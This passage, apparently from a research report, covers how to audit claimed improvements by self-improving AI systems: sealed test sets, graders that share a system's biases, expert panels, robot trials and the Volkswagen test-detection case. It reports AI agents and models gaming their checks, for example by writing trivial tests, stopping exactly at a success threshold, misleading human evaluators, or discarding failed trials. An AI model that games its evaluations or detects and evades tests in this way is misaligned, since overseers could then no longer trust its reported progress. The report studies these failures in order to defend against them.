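| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
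| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Timed out | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Forbidding an agent to weaken the tests guards against it deleting the ones it fails, but four of the six models did worse under this rule than with no protection. An agent can obey the rule by adding strict tests of situations that rarely matter. Requiring a candidate to beat a trivial program also left four models worse off. A candidate can easily do this while playing much worse than the incumbent.

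With the self-test gate, the agent still chooses the test cases but can no longer put a failing candidate into use. Of the five models that finished, only two did better with this gate than with no protection. The average true score across the five was 9.6 with the gate and 9.8 with no protection.

Every model did better with the sealed audit than in any of the four arms without an external audit. But the sealed audit differs from the self-test gate in several ways. The researchers, rather than the agent, choose the games, the games stay fixed between rounds, and the agent cannot see them. If the audit games also include the hidden conditions of the final evaluation, part of the advantage comes from testing under those conditions. The comparison therefore supports the sealed audit as a whole but doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from case selection alone.

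### Hiding the audit scores

The two audit arms differ only in whether the agent sees the scores. The sealed arm, which hides them, did better for five models and tied for the sixth. The difference was by far the largest for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, whose mean was 12.7 when the agent saw the scores and 35.1 when it did not.

That difference is uncertain because the two sets of runs meet or overlap. A mean of 35.1 with a half-range of 26.0 implies that the worst sealed run scored about 18 at most, while the best run with revealed scores reached at least about 18. Without Doubao, the averages are 18.8 for the sealed audit and 15.9 for the revealed one.

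Other experiments suggest that agents gain little from seeing validation scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu gave AI research agents either the scores or a single bit indicating whether a change had helped. On all eight datasets, the agents with one bit did as well as or slightly better than the others on held-out data. The researchers suggest that agents often choose between strategies whose effects are large enough for one bit to reveal.

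*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. With three runs per arm, final output averaged 110.0 when the agent learned only the verdict and 113.0 when it also saw the numbers. The ranges overlapped widely, and the share of wasted rounds was about the same. Neither study found the harm that appears in the Doubao runs, but both indicate that a developer can withhold scores with little loss.

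The experiment does not vary how often the agent may query the audit. Both versions of the audit return one answer per round and differ in how much information that answer contains. The study also runs for only ten rounds, compared with 200 in the REUSE experiment, so it cannot show how long a fixed set of hidden games remains useful.

### How much comes from keeping the incumbent

The main experiment did not give every arm the same number of proposals, so some arms may have gained from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller pilot on Breakout, with four models and the same number of proposals for each arm. Its averages, subject to rounding, were as follows.

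| | No protection | Self-test gate | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest true score during the run | 14.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Loss from that peak to the end | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Final true score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Updates rejected | 0 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

All three arms found programs of similar quality, but the unprotected agents later overwrote theirs. The self-test gate raised the final score by 6.2 points, and the external audit added another 1.5. About four fifths of the total gain therefore came with a gate that retains the incumbent program, even though the agent wrote the tests.

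In the main experiment, the same four models averaged 7.5 with no protection, 10.1 with the self-test gate and 18.3 with the sealed audit, so retention accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. Unequal numbers of proposals may explain some of the difference from the pilot, and chance may explain much of the rest. The pilot results include no ranges, and their whole-number counts of rejections suggest a single run for each model and arm. Models did better on average with the external audit in both experiments, but its contribution beyond retention could be small or large.

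The study also doesn't isolate the effect of retention, because the gate determines when retention happens. With MiniMax-M2.7, the self-test gate rejected nothing in the pilot, so it had nothing to retain. The sealed audit rejected eight updates for three of the four models. Once an agent has found a decent program, a gate that rejects most later updates will preserve it even if the gate is poor at distinguishing good updates from bad ones. The study has no arm that rejects updates at random at the same rate as the audit, which would show how much the quality of the verdict matters.

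Other work gives independent reasons to expect retention to help. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents repeatedly revise the data used to train a model. In 23 settings, the agent kept working after reaching its best score. Its last attempt scored below that peak in 18 of them and matched it in the other 5. A rule that returns to the best earlier version avoids this loss if the score used to choose that version is trustworthy.

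Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, show why the loop should store the old version instead of asking the agent to recreate it. They changed the instructions of an airline customer-service agent and then undid the changes. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original behavior, to within the normal variation between runs. When they used a newly written edit to undo the changes, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would produce. SEAL stores the complete program and tests, so a rejection restores the old behavior exactly.

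Wang and Qi also tried to vary only the quality of the verdict, by flipping a reliable grader's answers at random. With a grader no better than chance, the chosen update solved 6.7 percentage points fewer held-out tasks than the one a perfect grader would have chosen. But the trend was not statistically clear, and the experiment could have shown only a small effect, because the best of the eight candidates was only 6.9 points better than the average. They estimate that settling the question would take about 220 held-out tasks, eleven times as many as they had.

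### What three runs can establish

With three runs in each of two arms, the clearest possible result is that every run in one arm outscores every run in the other. If the arms were equally good, a particular arm would still win this way by chance one time in twenty. The reported ranges imply this separation for Gemini-3-Flash, where every sealed run scored at least 17 and every unprotected run at most 9. For Doubao, the means differ by 16 points, but the ranges overlap heavily.

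The agreement between models is stronger evidence than any single comparison. The sealed audit did better than no protection for all six models, which would happen one time in 64 if each comparison were an independent coin toss. It also did better than the self-test gate for all five models that finished, which would happen one time in 32 under the same assumption.

Three runs is more than most studies of self-improvement report. In a census of 90 studies that describe their work as recursive self-improvement, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop. The share was 14% in their human-coded sample. But three runs is still few by the standards of statisticians who study game-playing systems. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, notes that influential studies often use one, three or five runs, and estimates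 that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) shows that, on a standard Atari benchmark, conclusions based on average scores differ substantially from those supported by a fuller statistical analysis.

Guo and colleagues also compared the sealed audit with no protection for four models on three other games. The final score was higher with the audit in 9 of the 12 comparisons, tied in 2 and lower in 1. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs stayed at −21 with or without the audit. The largest gain was in MsPacman, where the audit raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's final score from 204 to 1,092.

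One of the nine improvements, GPT-5.5's on MsPacman, is in doubt. The study compares 801 points under the audit with 779 without it, but elsewhere gives the unprotected score as 879, which would make the gain a loss. Scores also varied widely between runs. For Gemini-3-Flash on the same game, the reported mean and half-range imply that one unprotected run scored more than 3,300 points and another less than 475. The study did not use the self-test gate on any of these games, so the results cannot separate the effect of the external audit from that of retention.

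### An update that the audit misjudged

In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Breakout, the sealed loop accepted two early programs and rejected the next 19. The second program scored higher than the first on the audit (14.2 against 12.7), but its true score was lower (13.8 against 17.6). No choice of slack could have prevented this false promotion, because the candidate had the higher audit score. A rule that requires statistical evidence of improvement might have stopped it, but would also reject some real gains.

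The mistake lasted because the loop compared every later candidate with the second program and had not kept the first. The gate did prevent further damage, since the 19 candidates it rejected scored only 5.7 to 8.0 on the audit. But the run ended at 13.8, not far above the 12.2 of the unprotected run with the same model. A developer who kept every accepted version and compared them on fresh games at the end would have a chance to recover the first program.

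## Expert review and graders that share the system's errors

The Atari audit used a program that counts points. No such program exists for much of what people want from AI systems, such as a good research paper or sound medical advice, so a language model or a person has to do the grading. Both can favor answers that are long, confident or plausible. If developers tune a system with one grader that has such a preference and audit it with another that shares it, new test cases will not correct the result, because the second grader will make the same mistakes on those too.

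### How a shared bias inflates an audit

Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a formula for the size of the problem. For any system S, let b(S) be the amount by which the grader used in development overrates S on average. The audit's grader shares a fraction λ (lambda) of that error. If its other errors average out to zero, then on average

audited gain = true gain + λ × [b(final system) − b(starting system)].

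Suppose the coding agent learns to add reassuring comments to its patches. The code is no better, but the development grader scores it 10 points higher. If the comments affect the audit's grader half as much, λ is 0.5 and the audit shows a gain of 5 points. Adding test cases would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true gain, which is zero.

A grader's constant bias cancels out when evaluators compare two versions, but a bias that grows from one version to the next distorts the comparison. Tuning tends to make the bias grow, because the candidates that the grader scores highest include many that it overrates.

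λ is 0 if the two graders' errors are unrelated and 1 if the audit uses the development grader in the same way. Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee a low λ, because models from different companies can share a bias. A different prompt can also reduce a bias in the same model.

Developers cannot work out λ from the two graders' scores alone. Suppose the development score rises by 12 points and the audit score by 7. Ignoring chance, the true gain could be 7 points with λ at 0, 2 points with λ at 0.5, or zero with λ at about 0.58. A reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias would distinguish these cases. If it shows a true gain of 2 points, the bias rose by 10 and the audit's grader shared half of it, so λ is 0.5. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest three references: a program that tests the claimed property, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labeled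 examples.

### A judge that came to accept more wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the self-play study mentioned earlier, gives an example of a growing bias. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school math problems and then judged its own answers. Training taught it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou checked the final answers against a key that the judge never saw. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20.

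Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise, relative to the model's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B (same family, larger) | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B (another family) | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.60 |
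| Llama-3.1-8B (another family) | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |

Every answer counted here is wrong, so every acceptance is an error, and the last column gives a rough estimate of λ. Judges from other model families shared less of the new bias than the larger Qwen model did, but still shared a good deal of it.

Zhou also tried a panel of the 4B Qwen judge, Gemma and Llama that accepted an answer only if all three judges accepted it. After training, the panel passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over the three runs. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have passed about 47% in this run. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge becoming more lenient, and a smaller part from their mistakes coinciding.

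Training the model against the whole panel raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. For a fourth judge, which had played no part in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

These are small models working on easy math, and Zhou also stopped them from reasoning step by step, to keep their accuracy low. A judge can wrongly pass only wrong answers, so the gap between its pass rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step and got 84% right, the gap was only about 9 points. When the experiment was repeated with Gemma as both model and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs. The danger is greatest when a system is still wrong most of the time, which is also when developers most want it to improve.

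### Graders that solve the problem first

Telling the judge to recalculate the answer did not help much, since it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, the acceptance rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the proposed answer in both cases.

The reason is that a judge with its own answer passes a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so if its answers are independent, it should accept at most about 7% of the wrong ones. The 72% under the first instruction shows that the proposed answer was influencing its calculation. The method needs final answers that can be compared exactly and a judge that can solve the problems. In a test on programming tasks, it made the weakest judge worse.

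A good reference answer also leaves a grader less room for bias. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had three AI judges, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, grade the same puzzle solutions against clean written answers. No system's score changed by more than 1.6 points between judges, and none of the judges favored models from its own family. With an earlier set of fragmentary answers, one judge had favored its own family by 1.4 points. But no one had trained the puzzle solvers to please these judges, so the result does not show how well a reference would limit bias after such training.

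Agreement between judges alone does not show that their errors are independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models can agree because both reason well, because both saw the test in training, or because they inherited the same habits. It proposes checking whether they make the same errors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges rated how wordy various models were. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with raw text length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Judges that all use length as a shortcut will agree closely, and averaging their ratings will not remove the resulting bias.

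Studies of self-improvement often rely on such judges when no program can grade the output. Of the 90 studies in the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 25 had some open-ended output. Human raters alone graded the audit in one of these, a model judge alone in four, and a mixture in 15. The other five reported no audit. In a system called MASS, the same model served as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Scores from AI judges improved, but results were flat on two benchmarks with executable tests.

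### Graders that change with the system

Some systems improve their graders along with everything else, because a fixed test eventually stops distinguishing good candidates from better ones. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge article about one such project, the researcher Alex Iacob describes the test as a ceiling that the agent cannot climb past.

If the grader changes between rounds, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. Pu and colleagues warn that a higher score may reflect a change in what the system measures. In the census, 14 of the 90 studies let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed external reference to govern the changes.

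*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful arrangement, in which a system evolves agents that write papers, proofs or code, together with the graders that judge them.

1. Within each phase, one frozen grader scores all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival graders and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as proofs that people have marked.
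3. At the end of the phase, a rival replaces the grader only if it scores higher on this fixed set.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old grader, so that the next phase does not mix two standards.

The fixed set limits how far the graders' accuracy can fall. If each grader's measured accuracy is within 2 points of its true accuracy on the set, a replacement can be at most 4 points less accurate than the grader it replaces. This does not establish that the agents' work is getting better because, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out, a fixed reference makes the graders comparable over time, but not the outputs they grade.

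A panel of three AI graders, one of them from the system itself, gave the evolved proof writer an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the evolved proof writer no longer led.

The paper writer's lead was more robust. Four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of its papers on average, compared with 21.8% for a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer at similar cost. Without the system's own reviewer, the averages are 42.0% and 25.7%. But individual reviewers accepted anywhere from 2% to 81% of the first writer's papers, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel.

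Iacob and colleagues also found that a reviewer evolved by the older method accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. They corrected this by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The new reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. Equal rates are correct only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, which is unknown because no human reviewer read them.

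### Correcting a grader against a reference

A cheap grader with a known bias can still be useful if evaluators measure the bias and subtract it. Lonkar includes this calibration step in the approval scheme described earlier. Evaluators draw a fresh sample, have both the working grader and a trusted reference score the incumbent and the candidate on it, and calculate

corrected gain = working grader's gain in the audit − average overstatement in the sample.

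Suppose an AI judge scores a candidate 8 points above the incumbent over 5,000 tasks. On a separate 500 tasks, the judge's scores show a gain of 9 points and a panel of experts finds a gain of 4. The judge overstated the gain on those 500 tasks by 5 points, and subtracting 5 from the original 8 gives a corrected gain of 3 points.

The correction has its own margin of error. If the judge and the experts disagree on 20% of the 500 tasks, the 5-point correction is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and the corrected gain of 3 points could easily be zero. Lonkar's cautious formulas require even more cases for calibration. The difference between two graders' findings can vary over twice the range of either finding alone, and doubling the range quadruples the number of cases needed for the same precision. This four-to-one ratio is why Lonkar's plan used 80% of the cases to check the grader.

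Lonkar repeats the calibration for every candidate, because an update can change the style of the output and so change how well the two graders agree. In Zhou's figures, the judge's pass rate before training was 51 points above the true accuracy. A developer who subtracted those 51 points from the final pass rate without recalibrating would have estimated an accuracy of 43%, more than twice the true figure. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that bias related to answer length varies between model families, so a correction made for one company's judge may not suit another's.

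The corrected score is only as good as the reference. If experts supply the reference, Lonkar requires evaluators to set the instructions, blinding and sampling method before seeing results, and to report how often the experts disagree.

### Authors judging AI answers to their own questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert review to test whether agents can do research. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed.

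An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received each team's main question, six days and $3,000 in model credits to write a conference paper. Researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's version. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering without help, but the reviewers found the choice of data and experiments poor and the conclusions unsupported.

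An AI system can produce papers cheaply, so a developer could generate a hundred, submit them all to conferences and report only the acceptances. Here, the researchers chose the questions, and the authors graded one final paper for each. The researchers withheld the results of two earlier trial runs that they judged too weak, but they disclosed that they had done so.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already spent months on their own answers, so they may have undervalued a different approach. They had also coauthored the study, and some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. All of this could have lowered the grades. But many of the criticisms are specific, and the agents' own AI reviewer made several of the same ones. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which is easy to check. Bias may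 have affected the exact grades, but it probably does not explain both rejections.

The agents could not tune their papers to the authors' grades, which came at the end, but they received AI reviews throughout. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. An outside AI tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, which suggests that an agent with access to several graders may give too much weight to the most lenient one.

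The reviewers' rejections did not need to be binding, because nobody planned to publish or use the papers. A developer who uses expert review to decide on a release would need the verdict to be binding.

The study gives strong evidence that these two papers fell short, but two papers are little evidence about AI research in general. Each paper received only one set of grades, so it is unknown how much another expert would have disagreed. When the researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different control software, they saw many of the same failings.

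### Disagreement between experts

Expert judgment is unreliable enough that its reliability needs measuring. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Adding reviewers helps if their errors are independent. Suppose every paper has a correct verdict and each committee is wrong equally often. If two committees disagree on 25% of papers, each is wrong about 15% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong about 6% of the time. Voting would not remove a preference that all the committees share, such as one for polished writing.

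*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) shows that clear instructions can bring experts into fairly close agreement. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, which builds evaluations based on expert judgment, so they have an interest in the result. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two experts who rated AI news reporting reached 0.83 and 0.69 on the quality of its sources, and experts rating its neutrality reached 0.72.

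The experts followed detailed standards that Goldfarb and colleagues had revised until people could apply them consistently. High agreement may therefore show only that the standards are clear, not that they are right. When experts still differ after discussion by a larger group, a majority vote decides the final label. Reports should include the original votes as well as this label, because the label alone hides the disagreement.

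Whether an expert's judgment deserves trust also depends on the subject. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A programmer who soon learns whether a patch broke something meets these conditions better than someone who predicts politics decades ahead. An expert judging a new kind of AI output may have had no such practice.

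### Reviewers whom the system can persuade

Unlike a program that runs tests, a human reviewer reads the explanation that comes with a patch. If the reviewer relies on the system's account of what it did, a well-written account can hide bad work. Unclear writing can hide it too. One reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues said the agent's paper was so "dense and heavily hedged" that it obscured what the agent had done.

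Zhou's experiment had no human judges, so it does not show that people would accept the same wrong answers. Two earlier papers that Zhou cites offer more direct evidence. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people, and models trained on their preferences, sometimes prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on human feedback can teach it to mislead the people who evaluate it. The second finding matters more for an audit because it shows how expert verdicts can lose their value once they are used to train the model.

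People and AI judges can also share weaknesses. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites a comparison in which both were susceptible to authority bias, the tendency to trust a claim because of who is said to support it. A system that learns to impress an AI judge with citations may also impress a human panel, so using a human panel does not automatically make λ zero.

Much like Zhou's judge, reviewers can protect themselves by working out their own answer, or at least what a good answer must contain, before they read the system's. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the authors had already done this by writing their own papers. Reviewers who do this may favor their own method, however. Evaluators can also mix in human work, as METR did with its software maintainers, and plant known errors in some outputs. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch indicates how far to trust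 their approval of the other outputs.

### What makes expert review an audit

Expert review can audit a claimed improvement if it satisfies the same controls as a test set, along with some that are specific to people:

- Someone outside the update loop chooses the experts and draws the outputs they will see.
- The experts grade outputs from the incumbent and the candidate without knowing which is which.
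- They agree on the criteria beforehand and inspect the work itself, not only the system's explanation of it.
- At least two experts grade some of the same outputs separately, and the report states how often they agreed.
- Their comments do not go back to the system or its developers while the panel is still in use. Written reasons reveal far more than an accept or reject.

Full blinding is sometimes impossible because an expert may recognise an AI system's style. Evaluators should then report this and consider whether it is likely to bias reviewers towards acceptance or rejection. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the bias was probably towards rejection, so an acceptance from the same reviewers would have been more convincing than their rejections were.

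Some researchers might argue that only executable checks should count, since persuasive wording doesn't affect a program's result and the result is the same every time. This is right where a program can test the property in question. For example, an expert's opinion adds nothing when the question is whether a function returns 12.

But a program's author has to decide what it will check, and that decision can be wrong. In the robotics study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng report, the program counted a reach as successful if the robot got within a certain distance of its target, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. METR's maintainers likewise rejected many patches that had passed every automated test. Executable checks still depend on expert judgment, which someone has to exercise before seeing what the system will do.

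Nobody can yet list in advance every requirement that a research paper or medical explanation should meet. Without expert review of such work, developers would have only AI judges and no human reference for measuring their bias. Developers can reasonably use programs to check whatever programs can test, AI judges to grade large samples, and experts to grade a smaller random sample, using the experts' grades to correct for the judges' bias.

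## Physical measurements as an audit

A persuasive explanation can sway an expert or an AI judge, but it cannot change the reading on a scale. When a robot tries to put a cup on a shelf, whether the cup ends up there does not depend on what anyone thinks of the robot. Physics determines the result, so the system's mistakes about the world do not distort the verdict, as they can when a grader shares them.

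*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, describes PlayWorld, which trains a robot's controller inside a learned simulation. When PlayWorld's builders left the simulation unchanged, successive versions of the controller earned more simulated reward but succeeded less often on the real robot. Without the real trials, the controller would have appeared to be improving.

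People still choose the conditions, the number of trials, the sensor and when to judge success. Suppose a sensor records whether a robot has lifted a cup. Luo and colleagues point out that such a detector is informative while a robot mostly misses the object. A later version may lift faster by squeezing hard enough to cause damage, and the detector would still record a success. The result also depends on when the cup is checked, since one that is standing after one second may have fallen over after ten.

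### Controls in a robot trial

If the robot resets the scene itself, it also selects its next test case. A robot that always puts the cup back in the same place can make its own test easier, even if nobody intended this. Someone else should draw the starting positions at random. Grippers also wear and calibration drifts over the course of testing. If the current system runs on Monday and its proposed replacement on Friday, a worn gripper could make the replacement look worse. Mixing their trials in random order spreads these changes evenly between the two.

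Developers can hide a test score from a software agent, but a robot's own cameras usually show it the outcome of each trial. Developers can instead freeze the robot's controller during the audit and avoid using the recordings to update it. PhysEvo, a system that revises its own tools, succeeded in 84% of 25 real-world trials, but it was still revising itself during them, so the trials were part of development as well as evaluation.

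A system can raise its reported success rate by resetting or discarding failed trials. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60 of 100 trials but can void half of its failures by stopping early. Its reported rate becomes 60 out of 80, or 75%. A laboratory robot could do the same by discarding low-yield chemical reactions as contaminated. As with broken test cases, the remedy is to count every trial that starts unless a rule set in advance excludes it.

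*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of AI agents as robotics engineers, includes this remedy in its kitchen tasks. In the final evaluation, a reset moves the robot to the next of its five trials, and missing trials count as failures. A log that the agent doesn't control records each outcome, and the agent scores zero if the log is missing or can't be verified.

### Learned success detectors

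Because watching thousands of trials is expensive, many laboratories use a model to classify each attempt as a success or failure from camera images. The recorded score is then the model's output rather than a direct physical measurement. Luo and colleagues cite FailBench, which tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 real and simulated attempts. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77.

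Let p be the robot's true success rate, h the share of successes that the detector recognises, and a the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average,

recorded success rate = a + (h − a)p.

If the best detector is equally accurate on successes and failures, h is 0.77 and a is 0.23. A robot that improves from 50% to 70% will then appear to improve from 50% to about 61%. Recording an improvement that didn't happen is more dangerous for an audit than understating a real one. If a robot stays at 50% but its failures start to look more like successes, raising a to 0.43, the recorded rate rises to 60%. Training a robot with the same detector encourages such failures, for the reasons given in the section on graders.

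As with other graders, evaluators can correct the result by having people score a sample of each version's trials to estimate h and a, then solving the formula for p. The correction makes the estimate less precise. At a true rate of 50%, an evaluator who knew h and a exactly would still need 3.4 times as many trials to match the precision of one who could observe success directly.

### Who scores the final trials

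Luo and colleagues examined whether studies on real robots separate the final scoring from the signal used for training. RoboCat, which collects some of its own training data, separates them by using learned models to judge success during training and people to count successes in the final evaluation. In SILVR, which learns from its own attempts, human judgments both select the training data and supply the final result. Q-Planning separates them even less, because its reported success rates come from the episodes it learns from, scored with the same human labels.

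If the same person grades cups in training and in the final count, and accepts cups that are about to fall in training, they will make the same mistake in the final count, as any shared grader would.

For 11 more systems, including PlayWorld, Luo and colleagues could not determine who scored the final trials or whether that scoring was separate from training. They stress that this gap in reporting does not mean the results are wrong. But it leaves readers unable to tell whether a published success rate comes from an independent check.

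### Passing the tests without doing the task

Simulated trials cost far less than real ones, so researchers can run many more of them. Their outcomes come from a program instead of nature, but it still matters who chooses the trials and what counts as success.

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) reports the robotics study mentioned earlier, from the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng. Coding agents rewrote a simulated kitchen robot's software over 123 rounds to get it to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, a task of about fifteen steps. The system accepted 57 changes that had passed its tests, but the robot failed all 486 attempts at the task.

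The agents could not edit the evaluator, which only people could change. It failed as a guide for other reasons:

- *It measured the wrong thing.* As noted earlier, the robot learned to stop exactly at the limit of its reach check. That limit was 0.85 meters from the arm's base, with 276 recorded successes between 0.849 and 0.850 meters, and the grasps that followed could not reach.
- *It tested some changes on familiar cases.* Between rounds 40 and 65, the system accepted 22 changes that fixed recorded failures the agents had already seen but made no difference in new scenes.
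- *It rarely reached the later steps.* In rounds 66 to 123, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step and only 2.7% passed the first four. At that rate, testing the fifth step 20 times would take about 740 complete attempts.

Even a real improvement could go undetected in such a chain. In round 118, a new grasp outperformed the old one in new scenes, including one from a task reserved for testing, but none of the next 60 attempts at any of the three kitchen tasks succeeded. Starting some trials partway through the task would test later steps more often, but someone would have to choose realistic starting points.

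Success on the whole task can mislead as well. The robot got an object into the sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but an earlier step had failed in 9 of those, and most of the successes were lucky drops. A user might not care how the object got there, but a developer who counted these drops as evidence of skill would overestimate the robot's reliability.

Better tests alone would not have solved the fridge task, because the robot often could not tell which shelf was the top one. The study is also a single run, during which Wang changed both the AI model and the tests, so it cannot show how much each problem contributed. It does show, through the count of completed tasks, that the number of accepted changes was a poor guide to progress.

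### Hidden conditions in RLE-Bench

RLE-Bench compares development scores with scores under conditions the agents never see. In one group of tasks, an agent has four hours to write a program that trains a robot's controller, and can request up to 20,000 practice episodes from an evaluation service. The benchmark then retrains the controller using the submitted program and tests the result. In 29 of 36 sessions, the submitted version scored higher than the agent's first practice evaluation.

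When the final test used the kind of task that agents could rehearse, practice scores predicted final scores to within 5 points. When it added hidden disturbances, final scores were lower than practice scores by 19 points on tasks from LIBERO, a set of robot-arm exercises, and by 41 points on tasks from RoboTwin, which uses two arms. Some agents invented disturbances to practice on, but none closed the gap.

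This pattern suggests that scores dropped more because of missing conditions than because of overfitting through repeated queries. If overfitting had been the main cause, scores should also have dropped on the tasks that agents could rehearse. This comparison is more informative for RoboTwin, where the final test used new scenes, than for LIBERO, where it used the benchmark's standard starting positions.

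The improvements may still be real despite the drop. Ma and colleagues compare the final practice score with the final test score, and disturbances would probably have hurt the agents' first versions too. Measuring the true gain would require testing the first and final versions under the hidden conditions.

All of this took place in simulation. Ma and colleagues warn that simulated performance does not establish reliability in the real world, and real disturbances could cause a larger or smaller loss. A simulator can also pause while a model computes its actions, but a real cup would keep sliding. Luo and colleagues describe an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in which robots had 8 to 76 seconds of movement per task, but the model needed an average of 55 minutes to compute its actions.

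### Accurate instruments and a predictable test

Accurate measurements can mislead if the system being measured can detect the test, as in the Volkswagen emissions case. To certify a car for sale in the United States, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a published schedule of speeds and measures the exhaust. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected this test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. On the road, the software weakened the emission controls, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

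Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both met it on rollers in the laboratory. Portable instruments are usually less precise than laboratory ones, but a small measurement error matters little when emissions are 15 times the limit. The road test succeeded because it removed the cues that identified the laboratory test. Building a test from recorded user requests can similarly keep a language model from detecting that it is being tested.

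The researchers had evidence from their measurements but could not stop the sales. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but later tests by California's regulator found little improvement. The company admitted to the software only after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

### Predictions made before the measurement

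CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has compared methods for predicting protein shapes every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are determining but have not yet published. Entrants receive only each protein's amino acid sequence. Automatic systems usually have three days to answer and human teams about three weeks. Each may submit up to five predictions, but must name one as its first choice. Assessors compare the entries with the measured structures without knowing who submitted which.

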